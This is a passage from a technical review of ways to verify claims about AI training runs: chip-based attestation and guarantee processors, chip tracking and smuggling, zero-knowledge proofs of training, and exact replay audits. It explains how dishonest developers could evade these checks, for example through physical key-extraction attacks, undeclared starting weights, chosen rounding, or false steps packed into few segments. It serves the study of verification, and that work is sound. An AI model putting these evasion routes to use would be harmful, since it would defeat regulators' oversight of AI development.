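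Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their records. A company could then prove that it trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues expect that the system could also verify architectures and training techniques, which would be useful if governments came to consider some safer than others. It could also show that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips, which would rule out undeclared training on those chips but not on others.

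If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could also permanently disable the chip. False alarms could therefore be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year.

Building the guarantee processor into the chip would give it the best security and access to data. Adding it to existing chips, for instance by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. Firmware updates would be faster still but need the manufacturers' help. The quickest option is monitoring software that runs in a trusted execution environment on the CPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies working on training records of this kind.

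### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They would remain useful for longer if the growth in computing power slowed. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip metering, of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to become widespread.

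Retrofitting could be much quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But in April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG and on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

Experts disagree about how ready the technology is. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, although they accept that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Ansari notes that Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low, and that Sastry and colleagues describe remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative". The sceptics' case is stronger for devices that must withstand a government than for signed counters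 in a cooperative company's data centre, because the counters already exist and mainly need protection from their owners.

### What companies and governments have deployed

By late 2026, no government seemed to require chips to keep evidence of training. Governments have paid more attention to where chips are. US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to prevent chips from being smuggled to China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the security mechanisms the bill calls for may include export certificates, periodic location checks and software authentication. None of these would show what a chip had trained. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says it does not require kill switches or other mechanisms that would limit what a chip can do. In November 2026 the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual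 defence bill.

It is unclear whether the chip industry considers tracking feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

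Estimates of the cost and value of location checks vary. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the checks are affordable, though not trivially cheap, and would produce useful leads but have serious shortcomings. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections.

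### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret from whoever has the chip. In a dispute between a regulator and a company, the company has the chip, with unlimited time and access. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 relied on physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats their products are meant to resist. WireTap recovered a key that Intel server processors use to sign attestation reports. Battering RAM broke protections on both Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail recovered keys from newer Intel and AMD systems and used them to make AI jobs on Nvidia GPUs appear protected when they were not.

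Shavit anticipated that owners would defeat attestation, and the plan relies on inspectors to find the damage that most hardware attacks leave on a chip. Ansari similarly argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no hardware can resist every attack. But the attacks of 2025 did not require opening the processor, so an inspector who examined only the chip might find nothing wrong. FlexHEG's enclosure would also protect the memory and other components, but nobody has shown that it could withstand a determined government.

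Another response is to identify GPUs by small physical differences between them instead of by stored keys, as Tee and Happel do in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method recognized up to 100% of the chips, but only in small-scale tests. It is meant to confirm a chip's identity and location, and would not show what software the chip had run.

### Dependence on a few manufacturers

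A verifier who accepts an attestation report also trusts the chip's manufacturer, which controls the keys and signs the firmware. Shavit mentions that a manufacturer might help a company by signing firmware that secretly disables the logging. A foreign government might also fear that the manufacturer had built surveillance into the chip.

The problem is greater when a developer trains on chips it designed, because it may then be both the prover and the source of the keys that support its claims. O'Gara and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies with chip projects.

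Public designs are a partial solution. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that stores keys and checks firmware. Outsiders can examine the design, but they still need evidence that the factory followed it. A guarantee processor from an independent supplier would reduce the need to trust the chip's designer.

The small number of suppliers also makes chips easier for verifiers to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. New chips would therefore be fairly easy to register at the factory.

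### Unregistered chips

Chips that companies already own are much harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Even 290,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four days if they all worked together at full speed. The smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites and owners, but a secret run would need only a small fraction of them.

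Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but think they might miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 · 10^26 operations in a year, thirty times the European threshold. Even at a third of full speed, a site that satellites might miss could therefore train a model well above that threshold.

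Building permits, sales records and whistleblowers could reveal some of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring declared data centres is easier, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort, whereas finding hidden ones becomes intractable as the training runs to be detected get smaller. Shavit describes a similar limit, because older and unmonitored chips determine the smallest run that the plan can reliably detect. Unregistered chips will matter less as newer ones replace them, unless training methods become efficient enough to offset this.

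### What a count of operations leaves out

Even a perfect count of operations doesn't identify the model they were used to train. The same number of operations on the same chips could train a model on medical records or on instructions for cyberattacks. It could also train one large model or ten small ones.

Shavit's snapshots connect a chip to particular weights, which the company must then explain with a training record. FlexHEG could also log hashes of the training data. Later designs combine chip evidence with replay, using network taps and confidential verification clusters. In all of these designs, the verifier uses the count to establish how much work must be accounted for and the training record to find out what that work was.

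A count can also mislead when one model builds on another. Ansari describes several ways to get around a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or using a larger model to teach a smaller one. In both cases, the meters would count only the new training, not the computation that went into the existing model.

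## Cryptographic proofs of training (2023 to 2026)

Unlike evidence from chips, a zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't require trust in a chip's manufacturer or the keys inside the chip. The prover can use ordinary hardware, and the verifier relies on mathematics and on a few problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. These proofs are sound against every computationally feasible method of cheating, which replay schemes have not achieved, and they reveal neither the training data nor the model's weights. Their main drawback is the amount of computation needed to produce them.

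In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) set out what a proof of training should establish. The prover commits to a dataset and a model, and discloses the training algorithm, including the architecture, number of steps, learning rate and batch size. It then proves that running this algorithm on the committed data produces the committed model. Sometimes the proof must also keep the data secret. For example, proving that a model was trained with differential privacy would defeat the purpose if the proof exposed the training data.

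### Turning a training step into equations

The prover starts by writing the training step as equations that use only addition and multiplication. For the one-weight model that predicts w · x, with a correct answer y and learning rate η, they are

p = w · x,  e = p − y,  g = 2 · e · x,  w′ = w − η · g

The first equation is the forward pass, the next two are the backward pass (which computes the gradient), and the last is the update. With w = 1, x = 2, y = 4 and η = 0.05, the prover gets p = 2, e = −2, g = −8 and w′ = 1.4. It commits to these values and proves that they satisfy the equations. If it had committed to w′ = 1.5, the last equation would not hold. A proof for a language model needs the same kind of list, with billions of entries.

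The numbers belong to a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to one less than a prime, with arithmetic that wraps around at the end. With the prime 101, for example, 60 + 60 is 19, and −2 is 99. Real systems often use primes of about 77 digits. Fractions are multiplied by a fixed scale to make them whole numbers, so 1.4 becomes 140 at a scale of 100.

Some operations are neither additions nor multiplications, such as the exponentials in softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tables small by splitting each input. For example, a prover could find e^(−23) by looking up e^(−20) and e^(−3) and multiplying them. Inputs from 0 to 99 then need two tables of ten entries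 instead of one table of a hundred. *zkLoRA* splits each softmax input into five parts, with a table of 65,536 entries for each.

The proof for each training step links the commitment to the old weights with the commitment to the new ones, and the next step has to start from that second commitment. Checking a separate proof for every step would be tedious in a long run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen, in which each new proof also establishes that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier checks only the last one. In the first version, that proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps the run had.

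### Checking a sum without adding it up

Many of these systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund and colleagues published in 1992. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a very long sum is correct while the verifier does hardly any of the adding.

Suppose the prover multiplies the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and claims that the products add up to 70. The two sides number the positions in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and write each list as a formula in the two digits x₁ and x₂:

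a = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and b = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂

Setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives 3 and 7, the third entries. The formulas also have values at other points, such as x₁ = 10, and the check makes use of them:

1. The prover adds up a · b for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, leaving x₁ open, and sends the result, 17 + 28x₁ + 8x₁². The verifier tries x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, gets 17 and 53, and confirms that they add up to 70.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x₁, say 10. The formula gives 1,097, which is now the claim to check.
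3. The prover sets x₁ to 10 and sends a formula for the other digit, 525 + 46x₂ + x₂². At 0 and 1 this gives 525 and 572, which add up to 1,097.
4. The verifier picks a random x₂, say 7, and the formula gives 896. At this point a is 28 and b is 32, and 28 · 32 is indeed 896.

A prover that claimed 71 would need a false formula in the first step, because the true one adds up to 70. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a random x₁ is almost certainly a point where they differ. The prover is then left with another false claim, which the comparison at the end detects.

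Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a million terms take 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs one value from each list, and the prover supplies each value along with a proof that it matches the commitment. To keep the data secret, the prover masks its messages with random numbers. It can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything sent so far, which turns the exchange into a file anyone can check later.

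Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and it suits this method because every entry of a product is a sum of this kind. The verifier checks all the entries together, using random combinations of rows and columns to reduce the whole product to a single sum. Multiplying a 512 by 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8.6 billion multiplications. The prover's side of the check takes on the order of 19 million, according to a formula in *zkLLMPoT*.

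A verifier that replays a random sample of steps will probably miss a single altered step. With sumcheck, one wrong number anywhere makes the claim false, and the chance of missing it hardly depends on the model's size. The longest sumcheck in *zkLLMPoT* covers about eight million entries and would accept a false claim with probability below 2^(−248).

### From logistic regression to language models

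Garg and colleagues built the first practical proof-of-training system for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training without a proof took about one second. Proving the checks on the data took 3,690 seconds, though the prover can reuse that work for other models. Proving the training itself took 518 seconds. An earlier attempt with a general-purpose proof system had run out of memory on 2,000 data points.

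They saved memory and time by combining two kinds of proof. Compact proofs like those above cover the arithmetic. For operations such as rounding, the prover simulates several parties that compute jointly on pieces of the data, and commits to a record of what each party sees. The verifier checks a few randomly chosen records for inconsistencies, and these contain too few pieces to reveal the data.

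Later systems prove the training of neural networks one step at a time.

| What the prover proves | Weights | Proving time | Data for the verifier | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole logistic regression run, Garg and colleagues | about 1,000 | 70 minutes | under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| One step of an 8-layer network, batch of 64, *zkDL* | 10 million | under 1 second | – | – |
| One step of VGG-11, batch of 16, Kaizen | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
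| One fine-tuning step of OPT-13B, batch of 1, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 4 seconds |

*zkDL* (2023) gains its speed by compressing the proof across the examples in a batch, the layers and the training steps, and by running on GPUs. Kaizen's time is slower for a similar number of weights partly because VGG-11 is a convolutional image classifier. It applies each of its filters all over the image, so it does much more arithmetic per weight. Kaizen's 15 minutes is the later figure, which *zkLLMPoT* lists as 882 seconds. The first version took 22 minutes.

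The time to prove a whole training run matters more than the time to prove one step. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove a step with a batch of 16 images. With batches of that size, 200 passes over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 take 625,000 steps, which would take 17.8 years to prove. With batches of 128, the same training takes 78,200 steps, which would take about 2.2 years if the larger batches took no longer to prove. (The figure of 78,000 from the proof-of-learning experiments omits the incomplete last batch of each pass.) *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also points out that Kaizen's network was a simplified VGG-11, smaller than the original.

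Proving the whole run would take much less time for the network in *zkDL*. At a batch size of 64, the 200 passes take 156,400 steps, which would take less than two days to prove at one second per step. A proof of the whole run is therefore already practical for small networks with a simple layout. Large provers could also prove different steps on separate machines at the same time, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

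Liao and colleagues handled much larger models by proving fine-tuning instead of full training. Their system, also known as VeriLoRA, covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA might train two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total and add their product to the original, instead of changing all 16.8 million numbers. The proof still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the whole model.

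Proving one training step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, so each step took about 13 minutes for the largest model, with only one text per batch. For that model, a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with 16 texts each could take up to five months on one GPU. It might take less, because Xia and colleagues found that one part of the work, opening the commitments to the frozen weights, hardly grows with the amount of text.

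Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the fine-tuning step itself. They give several reasons:

- GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use 256-bit ones, and multiplying two of those takes many smaller operations.
- The prover must account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this required about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.
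- Committing to the data is slow. With one common method, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a statement about them took 463 seconds on a powerful server.

If the same ratio held for full training, proving a $10 million run would cost about $10 billion. Costs are falling, though. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, VFT, that proves a fine-tuning step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs and combines the steps into one certificate. Proofs of inference, which show that a model produced a given output, have improved even faster. An earlier system needed about 0.4 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. The company Attestable now reports 0.019 seconds per token for one with 31 billion, though on a newer GPU. Training proofs could use some of the same techniques, but they must also cover the gradients and updates.

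### Proofs that skip the training path

A prover can avoid most of this work if the verifier cares only about the final weights. For models that have a single best set of weights for a given dataset, the prover can show that its weights are close to the best ones without proving how it computed them. Researchers presented this method, called an optimum-vicinity proof, at the CCS security conference in 2025.

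The one-weight model with loss ½(w − 3)² shows the idea. Suppose the committed weight is 2.98. The gradient there is −0.02, and it changes by 1 for every unit of distance, so the best weight must be 0.02 away. If a loss curves upwards by at least μ everywhere, then

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / μ

where w* is the best set of weights. The prover only has to prove one gradient over the whole dataset, however many steps the training took. It also gains nothing by choosing a convenient random seed or data order, since honest runs all end in nearly the same place. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets the condition. Deep networks don't, because their loss has many flat points far apart, and a small gradient does not show which of them an honest run would have reached.

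With decision trees, a proof can take a different shortcut and check the finished trees. XGBoost is a popular program that trains a series of trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. With exact arithmetic and fixed settings, it has only one correct result for a dataset. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves that every branch in the finished trees is the best available split. This establishes that the trees are what honest training on the committed data would have produced. The proof can check all the trees in parallel, whereas training has to grow them in order.

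ZkAudit, a system from 2024, does prove the training steps, but only once. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on the data (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data or model, such as whether the dataset contains a particular copyrighted text, and the developer proves each answer without proving the training again. Proving the training is the slow part, taking 328 seconds per step for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, according to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*.

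*zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's score and doesn't cover the training steps. The auditor first chooses an objective and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to them. Proving the score on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These proving times are sums of separate timings of each operation on artificial inputs, not measurements of a complete proof for a real model. Committing to the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

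The proof confirms that the committed weights fit the declared architecture, which is useful to a regulator, but a score is poor evidence of how the developer trained them. In one published example, further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who saw a loss of 0.99 could tell that the model predicted biomedical text well, but not whether the developer had trained it on licensed journals, pirated ones or answers copied from a competitor's model. The developer could also have added a backdoor triggered by a phrase missing from the auditor's texts.

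The same method can prove the result of a membership test on a particular text. But a model may not memorize every text it was trained on, so a normal loss does not prove that the developer left the text out of the training data.

### Exact proofs of rounded arithmetic

GPUs normally train models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Finite-field arithmetic has no rounding, so the order makes no difference.

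Provers usually represent fractional values as fixed-point numbers, which are scaled integers. At a scale of 100, 1.4 is stored as 140, and 140 · 140 is 19,600, which represents 1.96 at a scale of 10,000. To return to the original scale, the prover has to remove the last two digits and prove that it did so correctly. Garg and colleagues identify this repeated truncation as a major source of overhead. Even without any proof, training their model in the larger field took 11.5 seconds instead of one second.

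Wrapping around also makes cheating possible. In the field with prime 101, an error of 120 looks like an error of 19. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover could make intermediate values overflow so that a false model appears valid, and that earlier systems had gaps of this sort. Their protocol therefore also proves that values stay within a permitted range, which requires extra computation.

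The greater difficulty is that a proof about fixed-point training does not apply to a model trained in floating point, so the developer would have to train in fixed point. This is harmless for XGBoost, where the fixed-point version by Melissaris and colleagues is within 1% of the standard version's accuracy. But the developer of a frontier language model would have to give up the number formats its chips were designed for. A proof could instead follow the GPU's rounding rules exactly, but it would then need the order of every addition. Some designs for frontier training reduce the computation needed by proving only random samples of the GPU's own arithmetic, and dispute protocols do so by examining only the operation on which two parties disagree.

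Theorists have begun to work on proofs that tolerate rounding. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts sumcheck to claims that a sum is approximately equal to some value. Allowing a small error in each check is not enough, because a dishonest prover can shrink a large error round by round. Suppose the prover again claims 71 when the sum is 70. In the first round, it can add ½ to the true formula, which makes the values at 0 and 1 add up to 71. Whatever x₁ the verifier picks, the remaining error is now ½. If the prover does the same in every round, the error after 20 rounds is about a millionth, small enough to pass for rounding.

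In a finite field this doesn't help, because a number can't be nearly correct. For example, ½ is 51 in the field of integers modulo 101. With approximate numbers, the tolerance has to be much smaller than the error the verifier wants to catch. Bitan and colleagues show that the chance of accepting a false claim shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller relative to the claim's error.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this from single sums to whole calculations made of layers of additions and multiplications. It sets the tolerances backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every layer. In its analysis, the sufficient precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, which probably means many more digits than 8-bit and 16-bit training formats provide. The paper offers mathematical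 proofs but no working software for neural networks.

Approximate proofs would also be hard to use for a long training run, because honest runs drift too far apart for a proof that the final weights are close to the exact result. The verifier could instead ask for a proof that each step is approximately right, but would then have to choose a tolerance. That choice was a problem for proof-of-learning, though it might matter less here if the tolerance were much smaller.

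### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even an exact, practical proof of every step would cover only the training after the developer first commits to the model's weights. A developer could train a model on undeclared data, commit to the result as its starting weights, and then prove an honest run from there. Including the random generator in the proof would prevent this for a model trained from scratch, since generating weights from a seed is a calculation that can be proved like any other. It would not help with fine-tuning, where the starting weights come from earlier training. The proofs of Liao and colleagues take the original model as given, so they leave out most of the training.

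A valid proof also doesn't rule out forging, since other data might produce the same weights. For real networks, such data is much harder to find if the proof requires exact arithmetic than if it allows a loose tolerance. A dated commitment to the data before training would make forging harder still. But the developer could privately train many models on different datasets, then commit to a dataset and prove a run only for the model it liked best.

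Queries like ZkAudit's can check the committed data only for properties that a program can test. If another model wrote some of the text, the proof would not cover that model's training.

Anyone can compare published weights with the commitment. But if the developer offers the model only as an online service, the verifier would need proofs of inference for at least a random sample of the answers. Ruling out a second, secret model would still require evidence from chips and data centres.

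## Exact replay of sealed training records (2024 to 2026)

Cryptographic proofs use exact arithmetic, so they need no error tolerance. Replay needs none either if two honest machines always produce the same bits from the same training step. The verifier can then compare checkpoint hashes instead of measuring the distance between checkpoints, and can reject a checkpoint with even one altered digit. Ordinary GPUs do not always produce identical bits, so researchers first had to deal with rounding errors.

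### Why two GPUs give different results

Because computers round after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In the common four-byte format, adding them from left to right gives 23.3828144, while adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.3828125. Rounding both totals to two bytes increases the difference from about two millionths to almost 0.016. The second total lies exactly halfway between two permitted values and rounds down to 23.375, while the first lies just above the halfway point and rounds up to 23.390625.

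Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. A GPU splits the sum among many small processors and then combines the parts. How it splits and combines them depends on the number and size of the processors and on how quickly data arrive from memory, which differ between types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but different types gave different weights.

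*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of differing results. A chip can calculate a · b + c with one rounding or with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different makes of chip. The paper therefore distinguishes determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting the same bits on different hardware. A verifier needs reproducibility if its chips differ from the prover's.

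Exact replay defeats the attacks that exploited the tolerance in proof-of-learning. Even the tiny fabricated updates in the infinitesimal update attack would produce a different hash from the replay. However, exact replay can catch a false segment only if the verifier picks that segment to check.

### Recording how the prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let the prover and an auditor use different GPUs. Both compute each layer of the network in 64-bit numbers and round the result to 32 bits. Before rounding, the GPUs' results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

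Rounding fails when a value lies close to a halfway point. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the prover's GPU gives 0.50001 where the auditor's gives 0.49999. The prover gets 1 and the auditor gets 0. To prevent this, the prover logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too. But the auditor can't copy the rounding direction for every value. If the prover rounded 0.99999 up to 1, an auditor with 1.00001 would follow the log and round up to 2. The prover therefore logs a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks the rest "ignore".

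With this method, the auditor reproduced, bit for bit, the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million. Training took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. One training step of VGG-11 took about 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the first version of Kaizen's zero-knowledge proof.

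The log for each GPT-2 step took up about 20 megabytes after compression, with only eight short texts in a batch, so a million such steps would fill about 20 terabytes. The auditor used only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones it will need.

A dishonest prover could also choose the rounding direction in close cases. With 20 close cases in a step, it could choose from about a million slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the prover could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because every result would still come from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis of the risk to later work.

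### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids these logs by making every GPU add in the same order. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that wants to spread AI training over a network of untrusted GPUs. Their software library, RepOps, replaces the standard versions of common operations with ones that fix this order. In a matrix product, for example, the GPU can still compute all the entries at once, because no entry depends on another. Only the additions within each entry have to follow a fixed order.

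The cost depends on the model and the chip. The table shows how much longer training took than with Nvidia's optimized operations.

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 | 312% |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | T4 | 374% |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | A100 | 67% |
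| Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights (LoRA) | A100 | 126% |

Fixing the order wastes less of a GPU's capacity when the matrices are large, which is encouraging for bigger models. But this version of RepOps worked only on single GPUs and with four-byte numbers, whereas developers usually train language models on many GPUs and with shorter number formats.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

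Exact results also let a referee settle a dispute with very little computation. Verde uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more provers. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, the referee finds out who is wrong. Cryptographers call such schemes optimistic because they accept a result unless someone challenges it.

Suppose two provers disagree about a run of a million steps. Each sends the referee hashes of 100 checkpoints, one for every 10,000 steps. The hashes agree up to step 370,000 and differ at step 380,000. The provers repeat those 10,000 steps and send a hash for every 100. They then repeat the 100 steps in which the first mismatch occurs and send a hash for each. The referee now knows the exact step at which they parted, and each prover has repeated only 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. (Keeping 100 checkpoints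 of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few terabytes.)

A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix products. Each prover hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step, and the referee looks for the first difference:

- If the provers list different operations, the referee checks which one the client's specification calls for.
- If they list different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both agreed.
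- If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee repeats that single operation.

This takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed to repeat the whole step. Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search to let an auditor prove its case to a judge, who can do very little computation.

In both schemes, someone has to repeat the whole run before a dispute can arise, and at least one of the provers or auditors must be honest. If every prover in Verde is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts a wrong result. A customer can hire two competing cloud companies to do the runs, but a regulator would have to find a second organization with enough chips to train a frontier model, and the developer would have to give that organization the data.

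### The order of a sealed audit

An auditor that can't repeat the whole run has to sample it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, set out a procedure for outsourced fine-tuning in which the prover must fix its record before it learns which steps the auditor will check:

1. The client and the prover commit to the specification, which covers the base model, the data and the settings. They also fix the rule for choosing steps.
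2. During training, the prover commits to each step's batch, loss, size of update and resulting state, and links each commitment to the one before. Every few steps it saves a complete checkpoint.
3. After the last step, the prover seals the record by handing over hashes that cover the whole chain, and the auditor acknowledges them.
4. A public source of random numbers issues a value that did not exist when the prover sealed the record. The auditor uses it to draw the steps to check.
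5. The prover opens the checkpoint before each chosen step, along with the batches needed. The auditor replays from that checkpoint and compares the results with the record.

The prover must be able to submit only one seal. Otherwise it could prepare several and keep the one for which the draw turned out harmless. Besides the weights and the optimizer state, a checkpoint must include the random-number state, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule, which also affect the next step.

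Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on a language model with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned with LoRA for 100 steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked and then rejected step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. The audit stopped there, so it never reached the skipped update. The auditor also rejected steps 19 and 51 when they were targeted in separate checks, and it accepted an honest run.

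Xia and colleagues also replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. This is good evidence that exact replay works for fine-tuning at that size, at least when the auditor has the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover. At 7 billion weights, deterministic training with full recording took 13% to 50% longer than ordinary training, depending on text length. Hashing and committing accounted for less than one percentage point of the increase.

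The auditor sees the weights and the batches, so the client or developer has to trust it with them. In the tested version, the auditor's own computer also generated the random numbers, so anyone else relying on the result would have to trust that draw. The public source of randomness is meant to remove that need.

### How many steps to replay

If the auditor picks each step with probability p, a false step escapes with probability 1 − p. With k false steps, the chance of picking at least one is

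1 − (1 − p)^k

(Nguyen and colleagues' formula for segments has the same form, but its exponent is the number of segments drawn.) For a run of a million steps, a 95% chance of detection requires the following samples.

| False steps | Steps to check | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

With 1,000 false steps, for instance, solving (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05 gives p = 0.003. Random replay therefore takes little compute to catch a prover that skipped much of the training, but much more to catch a small change, such as a few poisoned texts. A typical step in Donaghy and colleagues' training run processed 1,152 texts, so a prover might fit all the poisoned ones into a single step.

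The spacing of the checkpoints also affects how much the auditor has to replay. If they are 100 steps apart, checking one step means replaying about 50 on average, so 3,000 scattered checks would take about 150,000 replayed steps. Checking whole segments is more efficient if the false steps are spread out. If 1,000 false steps all fall into different segments, a tenth of the 10,000 segments contain one, and checking 29 random segments is enough. But the prover can pack the same 1,000 steps into ten segments, and the auditor then has to replay about 26% of the run.

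Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by checking suspicious steps first. They ranked the steps by update size and change in loss, and took about 80% of the draws from the top 15%. The table shows how many draws gave at least a 90% chance of picking a false step in a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, and how targeting changed the time for a complete audit.

| False steps | Random draws | Targeted draws | Change in audit time |
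|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with four times the learning rate | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with four times the learning rate | 20 | 6 | −67% |
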